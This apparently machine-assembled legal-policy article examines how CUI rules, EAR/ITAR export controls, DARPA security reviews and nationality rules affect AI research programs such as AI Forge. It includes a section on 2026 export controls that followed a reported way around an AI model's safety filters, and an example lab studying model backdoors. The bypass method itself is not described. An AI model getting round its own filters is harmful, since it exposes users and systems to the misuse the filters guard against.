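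GovSignals does not explain the choice, but it fits the rest of the program. All AI Forge work has to be fundamental research, and under the Pentagon's contracts a project that includes CUI does not count as fundamental. A Level 2 requirement would suggest that DARPA expected CUI. Research offices watch for such requirements. CU Boulder's *CMMC Requirements* tells faculty that Level 2 or 3 "may indicate that a project is not considered fundamental research".

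The lower level also makes joining easier. A university can apply while still setting up its systems, although the final requirements depend on approval at the time of the award. Many participating universities might have struggled to meet all 110 requirements in time for such a short project.

Level 1 also gives researchers some practical protection. If a sponsor wants to send a team a controlled dataset partway through a project, the university can answer that it has no approved place to store it. The findings should not be federal contract information, because the team intends to publish them. It would be sensible for the subcontract to confirm this, since the definition depends on whether information is "intended for public release" and the sponsor might have different intentions.

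### The case for a middle tier, and JASON's warning

Some information needs protection but isn't worth classifying. If the specifications of a drone's camera were classified, for example, every student who used them would need a clearance, but without any protection, a foreign intelligence service could take them from a university server. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) notes that much of what adversaries want from the defense supply chain is stored outside government networks. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's inspector general examined ten academic and research contractors in 2022 and found that all of them violated the NIST standards.

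This is a strong argument for protecting inputs, but a weaker one for protecting outputs such as a general finding about AI models, which other laboratories can discover for themselves.

In a 2019 report to the National Science Foundation, the JASON advisory group recommended that the foundation support the principles of NSDD-189 and discourage agencies from using new CUI definitions "to erect intermediate-level boundaries around fundamental research areas". JASON was concerned that an agency could declare a whole field sensitive without having to justify classifying anything in it.

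The National Academies' *Overview of DOD-Sponsored Fundamental Research* concludes that CUI has "blurred the lines" and that its broad categories have created new problems. It suggests that JASON's advice might apply equally to Pentagon-funded basic research.

CUI has in effect brought back the Corson panel's gray area, which Reagan left out of his directive, but with looser conditions. To mark a result as CUI, an agency has to show only that the result belongs in a CUI category. The agency can then refuse to release it, which the panel would not have let a sponsor do.

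### Marking that goes too far or comes too late

The best-documented complaint is that CUI requirements appear in contracts that involve no CUI. Cummings describes EDUCAUSE's request that the Pentagon prevent this and train its program and contracting officers better. CSIS found that lead contractors do something similar, imposing Level 2 on small subcontractors in case they need to share CUI later. Neither source names a university project, and teams that accept such terms have little reason to publicize them, so it is hard to know how often this affects research.

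The Pentagon's weapons testing office, which publishes an annual report on how new systems perform, provides a clearer example. For fiscal 2021 it produced both a public version and a CUI version, and the public one omitted some test findings of a kind the office had previously released. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained and published the CUI version. The CUI category, which was meant to bring order to old labels, had reduced the information available to the public, although the office could argue that the omitted details would help an enemy. The omitted findings were similar to what SABER will produce.

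CUI markings can also be missing or late. In 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that defense offices had not done enough to ensure that CUI documents carried the required markings. As a result, a team could work with an unmarked file for a year before learning that it was controlled all along. Any results the team had already lawfully published should be protected, because the definition of controlled technical information excludes what is already public, but that exclusion does not cover an unpublished draft on a student's laptop.

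In 2024 the Justice Department joined a whistleblower suit over a Georgia Tech laboratory that did cybersecurity research for the Air Force and DARPA. The government alleged that the laboratory had no antivirus software and that the university had reported a misleading security score. Georgia Tech replied that the government had told it the research needed no such restrictions, and had itself publicized the findings. The university's research corporation settled for $875,000, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the laboratory's fundamental research should have been exempt.

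## The export-control exemption and what ends it

Contract clauses and CUI rules mainly affect what leaves a project, but export controls can apply during the research itself, because US law can treat a conversation between a professor and a foreign student as an export. The fundamental-research exemption, which lawyers often call an exclusion, means most university groups rarely have to think about this, but a team can lose it by signing a single clause.

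### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control civilian technology, including "dual-use" technology that also has military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control military technology. Under either set of rules, an engineer exports the design of a controlled thermal camera by emailing it to Paris or by explaining it to a French student in Pittsburgh.

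The conversation in Pittsburgh is a deemed export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the EAR use this term for any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Such a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. The State Department is stricter and counts every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held.

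A release happens only if the person learns something about the technology. Commerce explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly may not be enough, and that potential access alone does not count. Its deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A foreign student could therefore run a controlled program on a lab computer but might need a license to read its source code.

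J. Reece Roth, a plasma researcher at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for releases of this kind. He worked on plasma devices for steering drones under a company's Air Force contract, and let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student use the technical data. He also took project data on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Roth* (2011). A university group that studies attacks on drones for a defense company could be in a similar position.

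### The EAR and ITAR texts compared

Section 734.7 of the EAR exempts material that is already published. Section 734.8, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts research results intended for publication. The State Department covers both in ITAR's definition of "public domain", section 120.34, which is reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Public domain* (2022).

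| | EAR 734.7 and 734.8 | ITAR 120.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the research | Any researcher, institution or company | Accredited US institutions of higher learning |
| What is exempt | Technology and software | Information |
| Sponsor's review to protect patents or its own confidential data | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Sponsor's power to forbid publication | Suspends the exemption | Ends fundamental-research status |
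| After the sponsor approves publication | Exemption returns | No matching provision, but an approved public release is in the public domain |
| Presentation at an open conference | Exempt anywhere | Exempt in the United States |

The EAR defines fundamental research much as NSDD-189 does, but adds the condition that the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The definition does not depend on where the researchers work. For example, Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* shows that the national laboratory relies on the exemption for research it intends to publish without sponsor approval or citizenship limits.

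A nonprofit AI safety institute can use the EAR exemption on the same terms. An AI company can too, but only for results it is free to publish and intends to publish. Anthropic's findings on how its model linked Dallas to Austin could be exempt before publication because it planned to release them, but the exemption could not cover the model's weights, which it kept private.

Neither the institute nor the company can use ITAR's university exemption. This rarely matters for work on openly released models, which seldom produces military technical data. ITAR also leaves out general scientific principles commonly taught in universities. The gap would matter more if an institute measured how a military drone fails under attack, because a university doing the same work could at least argue that it was doing fundamental research. (On SABER the university would probably lose that argument too, since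 DARPA expects to approve publications.)

Lawyers and university staff disagree about whether ITAR protects a university's results before publication. The definition of public domain begins with information "which is published", and the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that unpublished results may not qualify until a government agency approves their release. In 2014, AUECO, an association of university export-control officers, described a more generous reading as the common one, in which the results fall outside ITAR because the definition mentions fundamental research. Commerce supported this reading in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, by describing the exclusion of fundamental-research results as a long-standing position of both agencies. The generous reading has better support,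 but a cautious university might still not rely on it for results such as a drone's failure rates.

### What the exemption covers

The exemption covers what researchers learn and write, but not their equipment. A team that ships a controlled thermal camera to a partner abroad may therefore need a license, even if it publishes every experiment it runs with the camera.

The fundamental-research exemption does not cover controlled technology that someone else supplies for the research. If a drone company sends a university the controlled design of its sensor, the design stays controlled, and a foreign student may need a license to see it. The university's own findings can still be exempt if they do not reveal the design.

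Under section 734.7, posting a paper or source code on a public website normally takes it outside the EAR. Authors can also send a manuscript to reviewers, foreign coauthors or the organizers of an open conference if they intend it to become public once accepted. Commerce counts research as intended for publication even if no journal ever accepts it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

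ITAR is less convenient for AI researchers. Its conference provision covers only open meetings in the United States, while ICLR has met in Vienna and Singapore. ITAR also does not mention websites, so a team with results about a military system should not assume that posting them puts them in the public domain. The safe route is to get the responsible agency's approval first.

### What ends it

Under the EAR, research counts as "intended to be published" only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. Commerce makes exceptions for a few kinds of review. A sponsor may review a paper solely to protect patent rights, if the delay is temporary, or solely to catch confidential information that the sponsor supplied. Federal agencies and federally funded research centers, such as Berkeley Lab, may also review their own scientists' work.

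The EAR list a defense sponsor's right to refuse publication among "specific national security controls", along with limits on showing unpublished results to foreigners and on foreigners taking part in the research. These controls suspend the exemption even if the sponsor never uses them. A general reminder that export laws apply, or that the government may classify information, does not suspend it.

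ITAR has a shorter test. University research stops being fundamental if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions on publication", or if the government pays for the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply. ITAR states no exception for patent reviews. It also refers to information from "the project or activity", while the Commerce rules apply to particular technology. A restriction on one task could therefore endanger the whole project's exemption under ITAR unless the restricted work has its own agreement.

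DARPA asks even exempt teams to send it their papers. Sending a courtesy copy does not seem to suspend the exemption, because the main rule depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, and DARPA claims no power to stop them. But in a note to section 734.8, Commerce treats research that a team voluntarily submits to government review as intended for publication "when" the team releases it in line with that review, which could mean that the exemption lapses until release. It would therefore be sensible for a team to state, when it sends the paper, that it will publish regardless of DARPA's comments.

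Researchers can also lose the exemption for material they choose to withhold, such as the working code for a published attack. Under another note to section 734.8, technology that a researcher decides to keep restricted becomes subject to the EAR, even if no sponsor asked for secrecy. The paper itself stays exempt. In most cases the code will need no license, as the next example shows, but the team should check before sharing it with foreign members.

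### A lab signs a publication approval clause

A hypothetical university lab studies backdoors in image-recognition models. It has a Canadian postdoc and a Chinese doctoral student, neither of whom is a US permanent resident. The university signs a subaward from a drone company with the 7000 clause and no written finding that the work is fundamental research.

Code the lab has already published stays outside the EAR. Unpublished project code loses the exemption on Monday because the researchers are no longer free to publish it. This can include code from the previous week if the clause covers it.

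Losing the exemption does not automatically mean that anyone needs a license. The university has to find out whether the code is on a control list. Commerce puts unlisted items in a category called EAR99, and releasing them to someone in the United States rarely requires a license.

| Material | Canadian postdoc | Chinese doctoral student |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor detector for open models, on no control list | No license | Usually no license |
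| Design of a thermal camera that Commerce controls for national security reasons | Usually no license | License |
| Attack code directly related to a military drone, under ITAR | License, unless a narrow exception applies | License, which the State Department normally refuses |

Even before Monday, the university needed a license to share the camera design with the Chinese student, because the exemption never covered material from the company. The signature matters most for the attack code. Until Monday, the university could argue that the code was fundamental research and share it with the whole team. After the signature, the code became controlled military data, and the Chinese student had to stop working on it.

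Most general AI code belongs in the first row. Robustness researchers should be aware of Commerce's controls on tools for creating or delivering "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses to take data or change how a program runs. These controls have broad exceptions, including one for people who disclose vulnerabilities, but they could affect a team that combines attacks on AI models with network break-ins, as SABER teams may.

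The university's export office now has to classify the code and decide who can open which files. At Florida International University, the export office draws up a plan to reduce the risk and applies for a license if necessary, according to the university's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*. The lab might give the attack code its own repository and discuss it at separate meetings. Sharing exempt code with the student before Monday was legal, but showing the student later versions requires a license.

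If the company and the contracting officer approve a paper months later, the EAR exemption returns for the paper but not for any code they haven't cleared. Commerce states that results again qualify as coming from fundamental research once all the restrictions have expired or been removed. The approval has to leave the researchers free to publish without restriction, so permission to share the paper only with defense contractors would not be enough.

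ITAR has no provision for restoring fundamental-research status, but it treats information as public domain once it is publicly released with the responsible agency's approval. For the finished paper, the result is much the same. On a strict reading, the information enters the public domain only on release, so the lab should post the paper before discussing its controlled contents with the Chinese student.

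Later approval would not excuse an earlier unlicensed release. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that an investigator who agrees to a sponsor's limits on foreign nationals can end the exemption and expose themselves and the university to penalties. A professor who accepts a publication restriction by email without telling the export office runs the same risk.

### Published source code and the Bernstein case

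The freedom to post source code is partly due to Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. He wanted to publish the program and a paper about it, but the State Department treated Snuffle as a weapon and required a license, so he sued in 1995. The government later moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department but kept the licensing requirement.

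In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication because officials could refuse a license without clear standards. The court limited its decision to source code and did not rule on object code.

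The decision has less legal force than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. Commerce relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final appeals ruling. Another federal appeals court did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Neither case concerned government-funded research, so they offer limited help to a team that agreed to a publication approval clause.

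Published software is generally not subject to the EAR, but section 734.7, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), makes an exception for published encryption software unless its source code meets certain criteria. This seldom affects interpretability research, but a team that develops new encryption to protect a model should check whether the exception applies.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Bernstein reasoning protects model weights. A writer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that it does not, because people use source code to share ideas while weights serve only as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare contributor thinks language models have a clear claim to be pure speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the speech argument against a California AI safety bill "quite weak".

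The narrower view is more persuasive for an ordinary commercial model, whose billions of weights nobody reads, than for interpretability research. A researcher might edit a model's weights to demonstrate how it stores a fact, then publish the edited model so that others can check the claim, which makes those weights part of a scientific argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the legal question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

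### The 2025 control on model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration added the weights of some AI models to the Commerce Department's export-control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, with a main compliance date of May 15, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

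The rule would have had little effect on university research. It excluded smaller closed models and all open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Universities cannot normally afford to train anything near the threshold. The rule could have affected a company's foreign staff, or an outside team that a company allowed to study its weights. Interpretability researchers often need access to weights.

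The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which the government had never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026.

Weights can still come under the EAR without a list entry of their own. According to both *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and the Harvard essay, they are the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology. Publishing them normally takes them outside the EAR. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints.

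### The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. Commerce uses such letters to tell a company that it needs a license for something the published rules would otherwise allow. They take effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had fairly regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

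This letter was much broader. Anthropic needed a license to send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

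Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

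On June 26 Commerce let listed partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, after evaluating "diversion risks", a phrase quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

#### The government's reasons

The government was worried about hacking. Mythos 5 is particularly good at finding flaws in software, and filters were supposed to stop Fable 5's users from using such abilities. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way around the filters. He said Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered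 export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

The government's best argument is that waiting months for a public rule could be dangerous if a model can help an enemy break into important systems. Mayer Brown, although skeptical of the legal theory, accepts that public reports of the models' abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence. But Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reports on a copy of the letter.

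#### The critics

Most legal criticism is aimed at the claim that using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

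Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled person can sometimes do. Commerce does not treat releasing object code as a deemed export, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count.

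Rozenshtein describes a theory more favorable to the government. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify. If a model wrote instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the answer could be an export. This theory could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for barring every foreign user from the model entirely.

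Another problem is that Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreign persons of every nationality and occupation. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person.

Other critics objected to the process. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* accuses the government of using export controls selectively, without published criteria, against a company it disliked. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and were not legally required to.

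The critics have the better legal argument on remote access, at least under Commerce's earlier interpretations. No court seems to have settled the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. When Commerce issued its formal rule on remote access in November, it required licenses for chips going to overseas data centers, which avoids treating remote use as an export.

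### Whether controls on a model reach research about it

Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention research about them. A paper explaining how Fable 5 represents the names of states, or how often its filters fail, describes the model without giving anyone a copy. If the authors are free to publish and intend to, section 734.8 places their results outside the EAR. Commerce can use section 744.22 only for items subject to the EAR, so it could not use it to stop such a paper.

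The Export Control Reform Act is a less certain limit, because Commerce might try to write a new interim control under it. A control on scientific findings would conflict with decades of policy and invite a First Amendment challenge much like Bernstein's. The June letter contains no sign that Commerce wanted such a control.

Access to the model is much less secure, because the exemption does not cover controlled technology that researchers receive as an input. If Commerce was right that using Fable 5 counts as a release, a university would have needed a license for a foreign student to run experiments on it, even though the whole team could have read and published the results. US citizens also lost access because Anthropic turned the models off. An AI Forge team that relies on cloud access to a commercial model could lose several weeks of a 12-month project this way.

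Controls on weights would hurt interpretability researchers most. Rozenshtein warns that the controls could keep some of Anthropic's foreign employees from fixing the problems that worried the government. The June 26 exception for those employees suggests that Commerce came to agree, although the exception at first applied only to Mythos 5.

The June controls began with a robustness finding, a way around a model's filters. The government did not restrict the finding itself, but a company that sees such a finding lead to a worldwide shutdown may become more reluctant to let outsiders test its models or publish the results. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models in October, so researchers can't easily judge how likely another shutdown is. A team that depends on one commercial model would do well to repeat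 its main experiments on an openly released one, which no company can switch off.

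## Limits on who may take part in the research

A research team may be free to publish all its results but unable to include a particular person. DARPA checks the foreign ties of the leading researchers on every fundamental research proposal it intends to fund, and AI Forge adds rules based on nationality. These checks and rules affect who is named on a paper without giving the sponsor control over its contents.

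### What the security review covers

Under the Pentagon's June 2023 policy, DARPA's security staff check a proposal for foreign influence after a program manager has selected it on scientific merit. They review only "covered individuals", the researchers the university designates as essential to the project. These are normally the professor in charge and any co-leads, so most doctoral students are not reviewed.

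Each covered individual fills in two standard forms. One is a biographical sketch with the person's education, appointments and research output. The other lists all current and pending research support, including in-kind contributions, whether or not the Pentagon pays for the work. DARPA also asks for the researcher's ORCID number, a permanent identifier that links scientists to their publications and so makes it easy to look up their co-authors.

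Reviewers compare the forms and public information with the Pentagon's decision matrix. DARPA's instructions still cite the May 2025 version, which simplified the original and added new requirements from Congress. The Department of War replaced that version in March 2026 with the one summarized below. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

| Type of tie | Rules out funding | Requires mitigation, if within the past five years |
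|---|---|---|
| Foreign talent programs | Taking part in a "malign" program now | Having taken part in one, or having a co-author who takes part |
| Research funding | Nothing | Money from a country or entity of concern |
| Patents | Nothing | Filing a US-funded invention in a country of concern before filing it in the United States, or sharing a patent with someone at a listed entity |
| Listed entities | Doing the proposed research with a listed entity or its employees, or having funding links with one | An affiliation with a listed entity, or a co-author who has one |

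Talent programs recruit researchers from abroad with money, titles or a second post. A program can count as malign if it asks for something improper in return, such as handing over unpublished results or hiding the arrangement from the researcher's employer.

The matrix's definition of affiliation excludes students but includes postdocs and visiting, part-time and honorary posts. A paper written with a professor at a listed university therefore requires mitigation, but one written with a doctoral student there probably does not. Some AI papers have dozens of authors, and a single co-author with a listed affiliation is enough to require mitigation.

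### Mitigation, refusal and challenge

In a memorandum to its staff, DARPA (2025) describes five levels, from "No Mitigation Needed" to "Prohibited". A program manager can accept a mitigation plan at the second level and an office director at the third. At the fourth, "Mitigation Measures Required", only DARPA's director or deputy director can accept the plan, and DARPA must deny the award if the two sides can't agree on one.

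The 2026 matrix no longer has the two middle levels. If DARPA still follows its memorandum, one paper with a listed co-author is now enough to send a proposal straight to the director's office. A program manager in a hurry might prefer a team whose proposal doesn't need that step.

Each program decides case by case what mitigation to require. A university might, for example, replace a team member or promise that a professor will not work with a certain laboratory during the award. A shared paper is not in itself a ground for rejection, but DARPA may deny the award if the university refuses or can't carry out the mitigation DARPA asks for.

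The university can respond while it negotiates the award. If it challenges a refusal, the under secretary for research and engineering can change the security finding on evidence that DARPA applied the policy inconsistently or misread it. The case then returns to DARPA for a funding decision. Only the university can bring this challenge. According to AAU, the fiscal 2024 defense act separately requires the Pentagon to notify individuals it suspects of knowingly engaging with listed entities, and provides for appeals.

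After the award, a university that learns that a team member has a prohibited or risky tie must notify the government within five business days. The government then has 30 business days to investigate and may end the award. If the government does not reply in that time, the university may presume that the government sees no threat. DARPA also spot-checks awards that it originally cleared without mitigation.

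DARPA does not collect or consider researchers' nationality for this review, so a Chinese citizen in Pittsburgh with none of these ties needs no mitigation. A visiting post at Beihang University in Beijing requires mitigation even if the researcher is a US citizen.

### AI Forge's nationality rules

In its June 2026 request for information on AI Forge, DARPA expected to limit all designated key personnel, including key research staff, to US citizens and permanent residents. GovSignals later gave applicants a narrower rule, under which only citizens and permanent residents may be the principal investigator, who leads the project, or a co-principal investigator. A person on an H-1B visa, which is for skilled foreign workers, may still be a faculty researcher or technical lead.

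Every foreign participant also needs approval, and permanent residents count as foreign for this purpose. Each submits a "Foreign National Acknowledgement and Justification", completes DARPA's visitor form and uploads two identity documents. A team can name someone in its abstract before approval, but that person cannot take part in the pitch phase without it. A team of only US citizens also signs the form, selecting "No Foreign National Participation Required".

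Suppose the backdoor lab with the Canadian postdoc and the Chinese doctoral student applies, and also has an assistant professor from India who is a permanent resident. All three need approval. The assistant professor can be a co-lead, but the postdoc and the student can only have roles other than lead or co-lead. Only lead and co-lead investigators may speak at Pitch Day, so the postdoc can't present the project even if it was the postdoc's idea. If the government turns down the student, the lab can still publish everything it finds, but the student can't work on the project and so can't claim authorship.

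GovSignals gives applicants no grounds for refusal, no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. Delay alone could harm a 12-month project. Later changes to the team also need approval, so a foreign postdoc recruited in the third month may not be able to start work right away.

### Whether the rules fit fundamental research

Under Pentagon guidance, agencies should not restrict who works on fundamental research awards, and Reagan's directive protects both the conduct and the reporting of such research, except where statutes provide otherwise. AI Forge's rules appear to conflict with both. DARPA could argue that the rule on lead investigators only determines who may compete, like the rule that limits the program to US universities, and that the approval process does not exclude anyone in advance. The first argument has some merit, but the second is weaker because a team whose members need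 permission is restricted even if the government usually grants it.

GovSignals cites no statute that requires either rule. Export law cannot be the reason permanent residents need approval, because it does not treat them as foreign persons.

The universities' bigger worry is the fundamental-research exemption, which they can lose if they accept government controls on who has access to the research. AI Forge arguably ends the exemption, because Commerce counts limits on foreigners' participation among the controls that suspend it, and AI Forge bars most foreigners from leading a project and requires approval for the rest. The exemption depends on the terms a university accepts, so GovSignals's description of the work as fundamental doesn't preserve it. A sponsor's power to block a paper counts as a control even if the sponsor never uses it, and the power to reject a participant should count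 too.

The exemption arguably survives because such controls are meant to protect the information that comes out of the research, and AI Forge doesn't appear to protect any. A Canadian technical lead can see every result, and the team should release its work under an open-source license, so denying the Canadian the title of co-lead keeps nothing secret. The approval may also only let someone attend a meeting with government officials, since applicants enter "AI Forge Pitch Day" as the purpose on the visitor form. In that case, it is an ordinary visitor check and not a control on research.

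The second argument is clearly stronger for the rule on lead investigators, but the approval rule is a closer case. GovSignals ties the visitor form to Pitch Day in its answers, but it also applies the same paperwork to foreign nationals' participation in general. The exemption probably still applies, because everyone on the team can share the results, including with foreigners. That would be much harder to argue if the government used the approval process to keep a student out of the laboratory. A university can reduce the risk by asking for its subcontract to state that approval applies only to program events and that the university decides who works on the research.

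Losing the exemption would also restrict the lab less here than on a drone project, because the lab usually wouldn't need a license to give its foreign members code for studying open models.

### The enlarged list of foreign institutions

Three actions in 2026 extend beyond a project's staff to their coauthors. First, in July, the Pentagon expanded the list of foreign institutions it keeps under Section 1286 of the defense act for fiscal 2019. The new version, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, includes 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks. Kharon reports that the Pentagon added three of China's most prominent civilian universities: Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong.

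The list covers institutions that do a good deal of AI research, including the University of Science and Technology of China, Harbin Institute of Technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, Skoltech in Russia and Sharif University in Iran. It includes only one part of Tsinghua University, a center for international security, and does not include Peking University. But the Pentagon's matrix uses twelve other lists, which a team must also check.

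The ban on funded collaboration with listed institutions bars anyone at Fudan from working on a Pentagon-funded university project or co-authoring the resulting paper. The assistant secretary for science and technology can waive the legal ban for a particular award on national security grounds.

The same US professor can still use other money to write a different paper with a Fudan colleague, but any proposal the professor submits to the Pentagon over the next five years will then require mitigation. Reviewers use the lists as they stand on the day of the review, so a paper from 2023 counts even though Fudan was not on this list then. Careful researchers can't fully protect themselves, because the Pentagon plans to update the list at least once a year. Leaving the colleague's name off the paper would be dishonest, and reviewers treat a pattern of omitted foreign ties as a further concern.

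Universities may also apply the ban more broadly than its wording requires. The matrix refers to a listed institution's employees, but UNC Charlotte's *Faculty researchers encouraged to review updated federal research restrictions* describes the ban as covering research with "individuals affiliated with a listed entity", a phrase that could include an honorary professor in a third country. The Pentagon encourages such caution. It warns in its introduction to the list that working with an affiliated individual is a "compliance risk", and in a news release it advises "strict caution" about collaboration, funding and data-sharing with any listed institution.

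The ban also covers the use of equipment from listed entities, but the matrix does not define equipment. A Chinese-made drone used to test a camera attack would presumably be covered if its maker is listed. The missing definition also creates a less obvious problem for interpretability researchers, many of whom study openly released Chinese models. Commerce put Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, on one of the thirteen lists in January 2025. Downloaded weights are not equipment in the ordinary sense, but a team planning to build a project on them should first get a written answer on whether the ban applies.

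### The order to 30 universities

On August 17, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had ordered about 30 universities to review their foreign research ties (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026, *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*). To receive future federal research funding, each university had to audit all identified foreign collaborations, assess whether they exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and adopt mitigation plans that included ending "problematic partnerships". Reports were due by August 31.

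Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* names DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory among the funding sources at risk, and Harvard, MIT and Cornell among the recipients of the order. A partial list from DefenseScoop also includes Johns Hopkins, New York University, Stony Brook and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. All seven participate in the AI Forge forum. The Pentagon did not publicly explain how it chose the 30 recipients.

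The announced steps include no rule about papers, but a joint paper is the easiest evidence of a partnership to find. Two weeks is also very little time for a large university to judge each collaboration separately. With federal funding at stake, a university has reason to end harmless projects along with risky ones, and so lose any papers those projects would have produced. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that institutions had cut foreign research ties by October to comply.

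### NSF's planned ban

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which developed AI Forge with DARPA, is planning a similar restriction for the researchers it funds. In a letter of July 8, 2026, NSF announced that it would prohibit them from collaborating with organizations on the government's restricted-party lists, and that it intended to start in fiscal 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). That fiscal year began in October, but the restrictions were still a proposal in early December. By then NSF had dropped some of its most controversial ideas, according to *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026).

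NSF funds much of the academic computer science that the Pentagon does not. In principle, a professor with a Pentagon project can keep working with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong on a separate NSF grant. A ban like the one in the July letter would rule this out, along with co-authorship on NSF-funded papers. The professor could still use private money, but the resulting papers would come up in the Pentagon's five-year review.

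### The security case and the reply

Much of the pressure for these measures came from Congress. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 involved collaboration with Chinese institutions. More than 700 of those papers involved institutions tied to China's defense research and industry. Emil Michael, the under secretary, responded in January 2026 by promising a damage assessment of selected cases.

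John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, also backed the August audits and wants other research agencies to follow the Pentagon. The committee says that many of the 30 universities had already appeared in its investigations, and that it had sometimes found efforts to obscure relationships or mislead officials.

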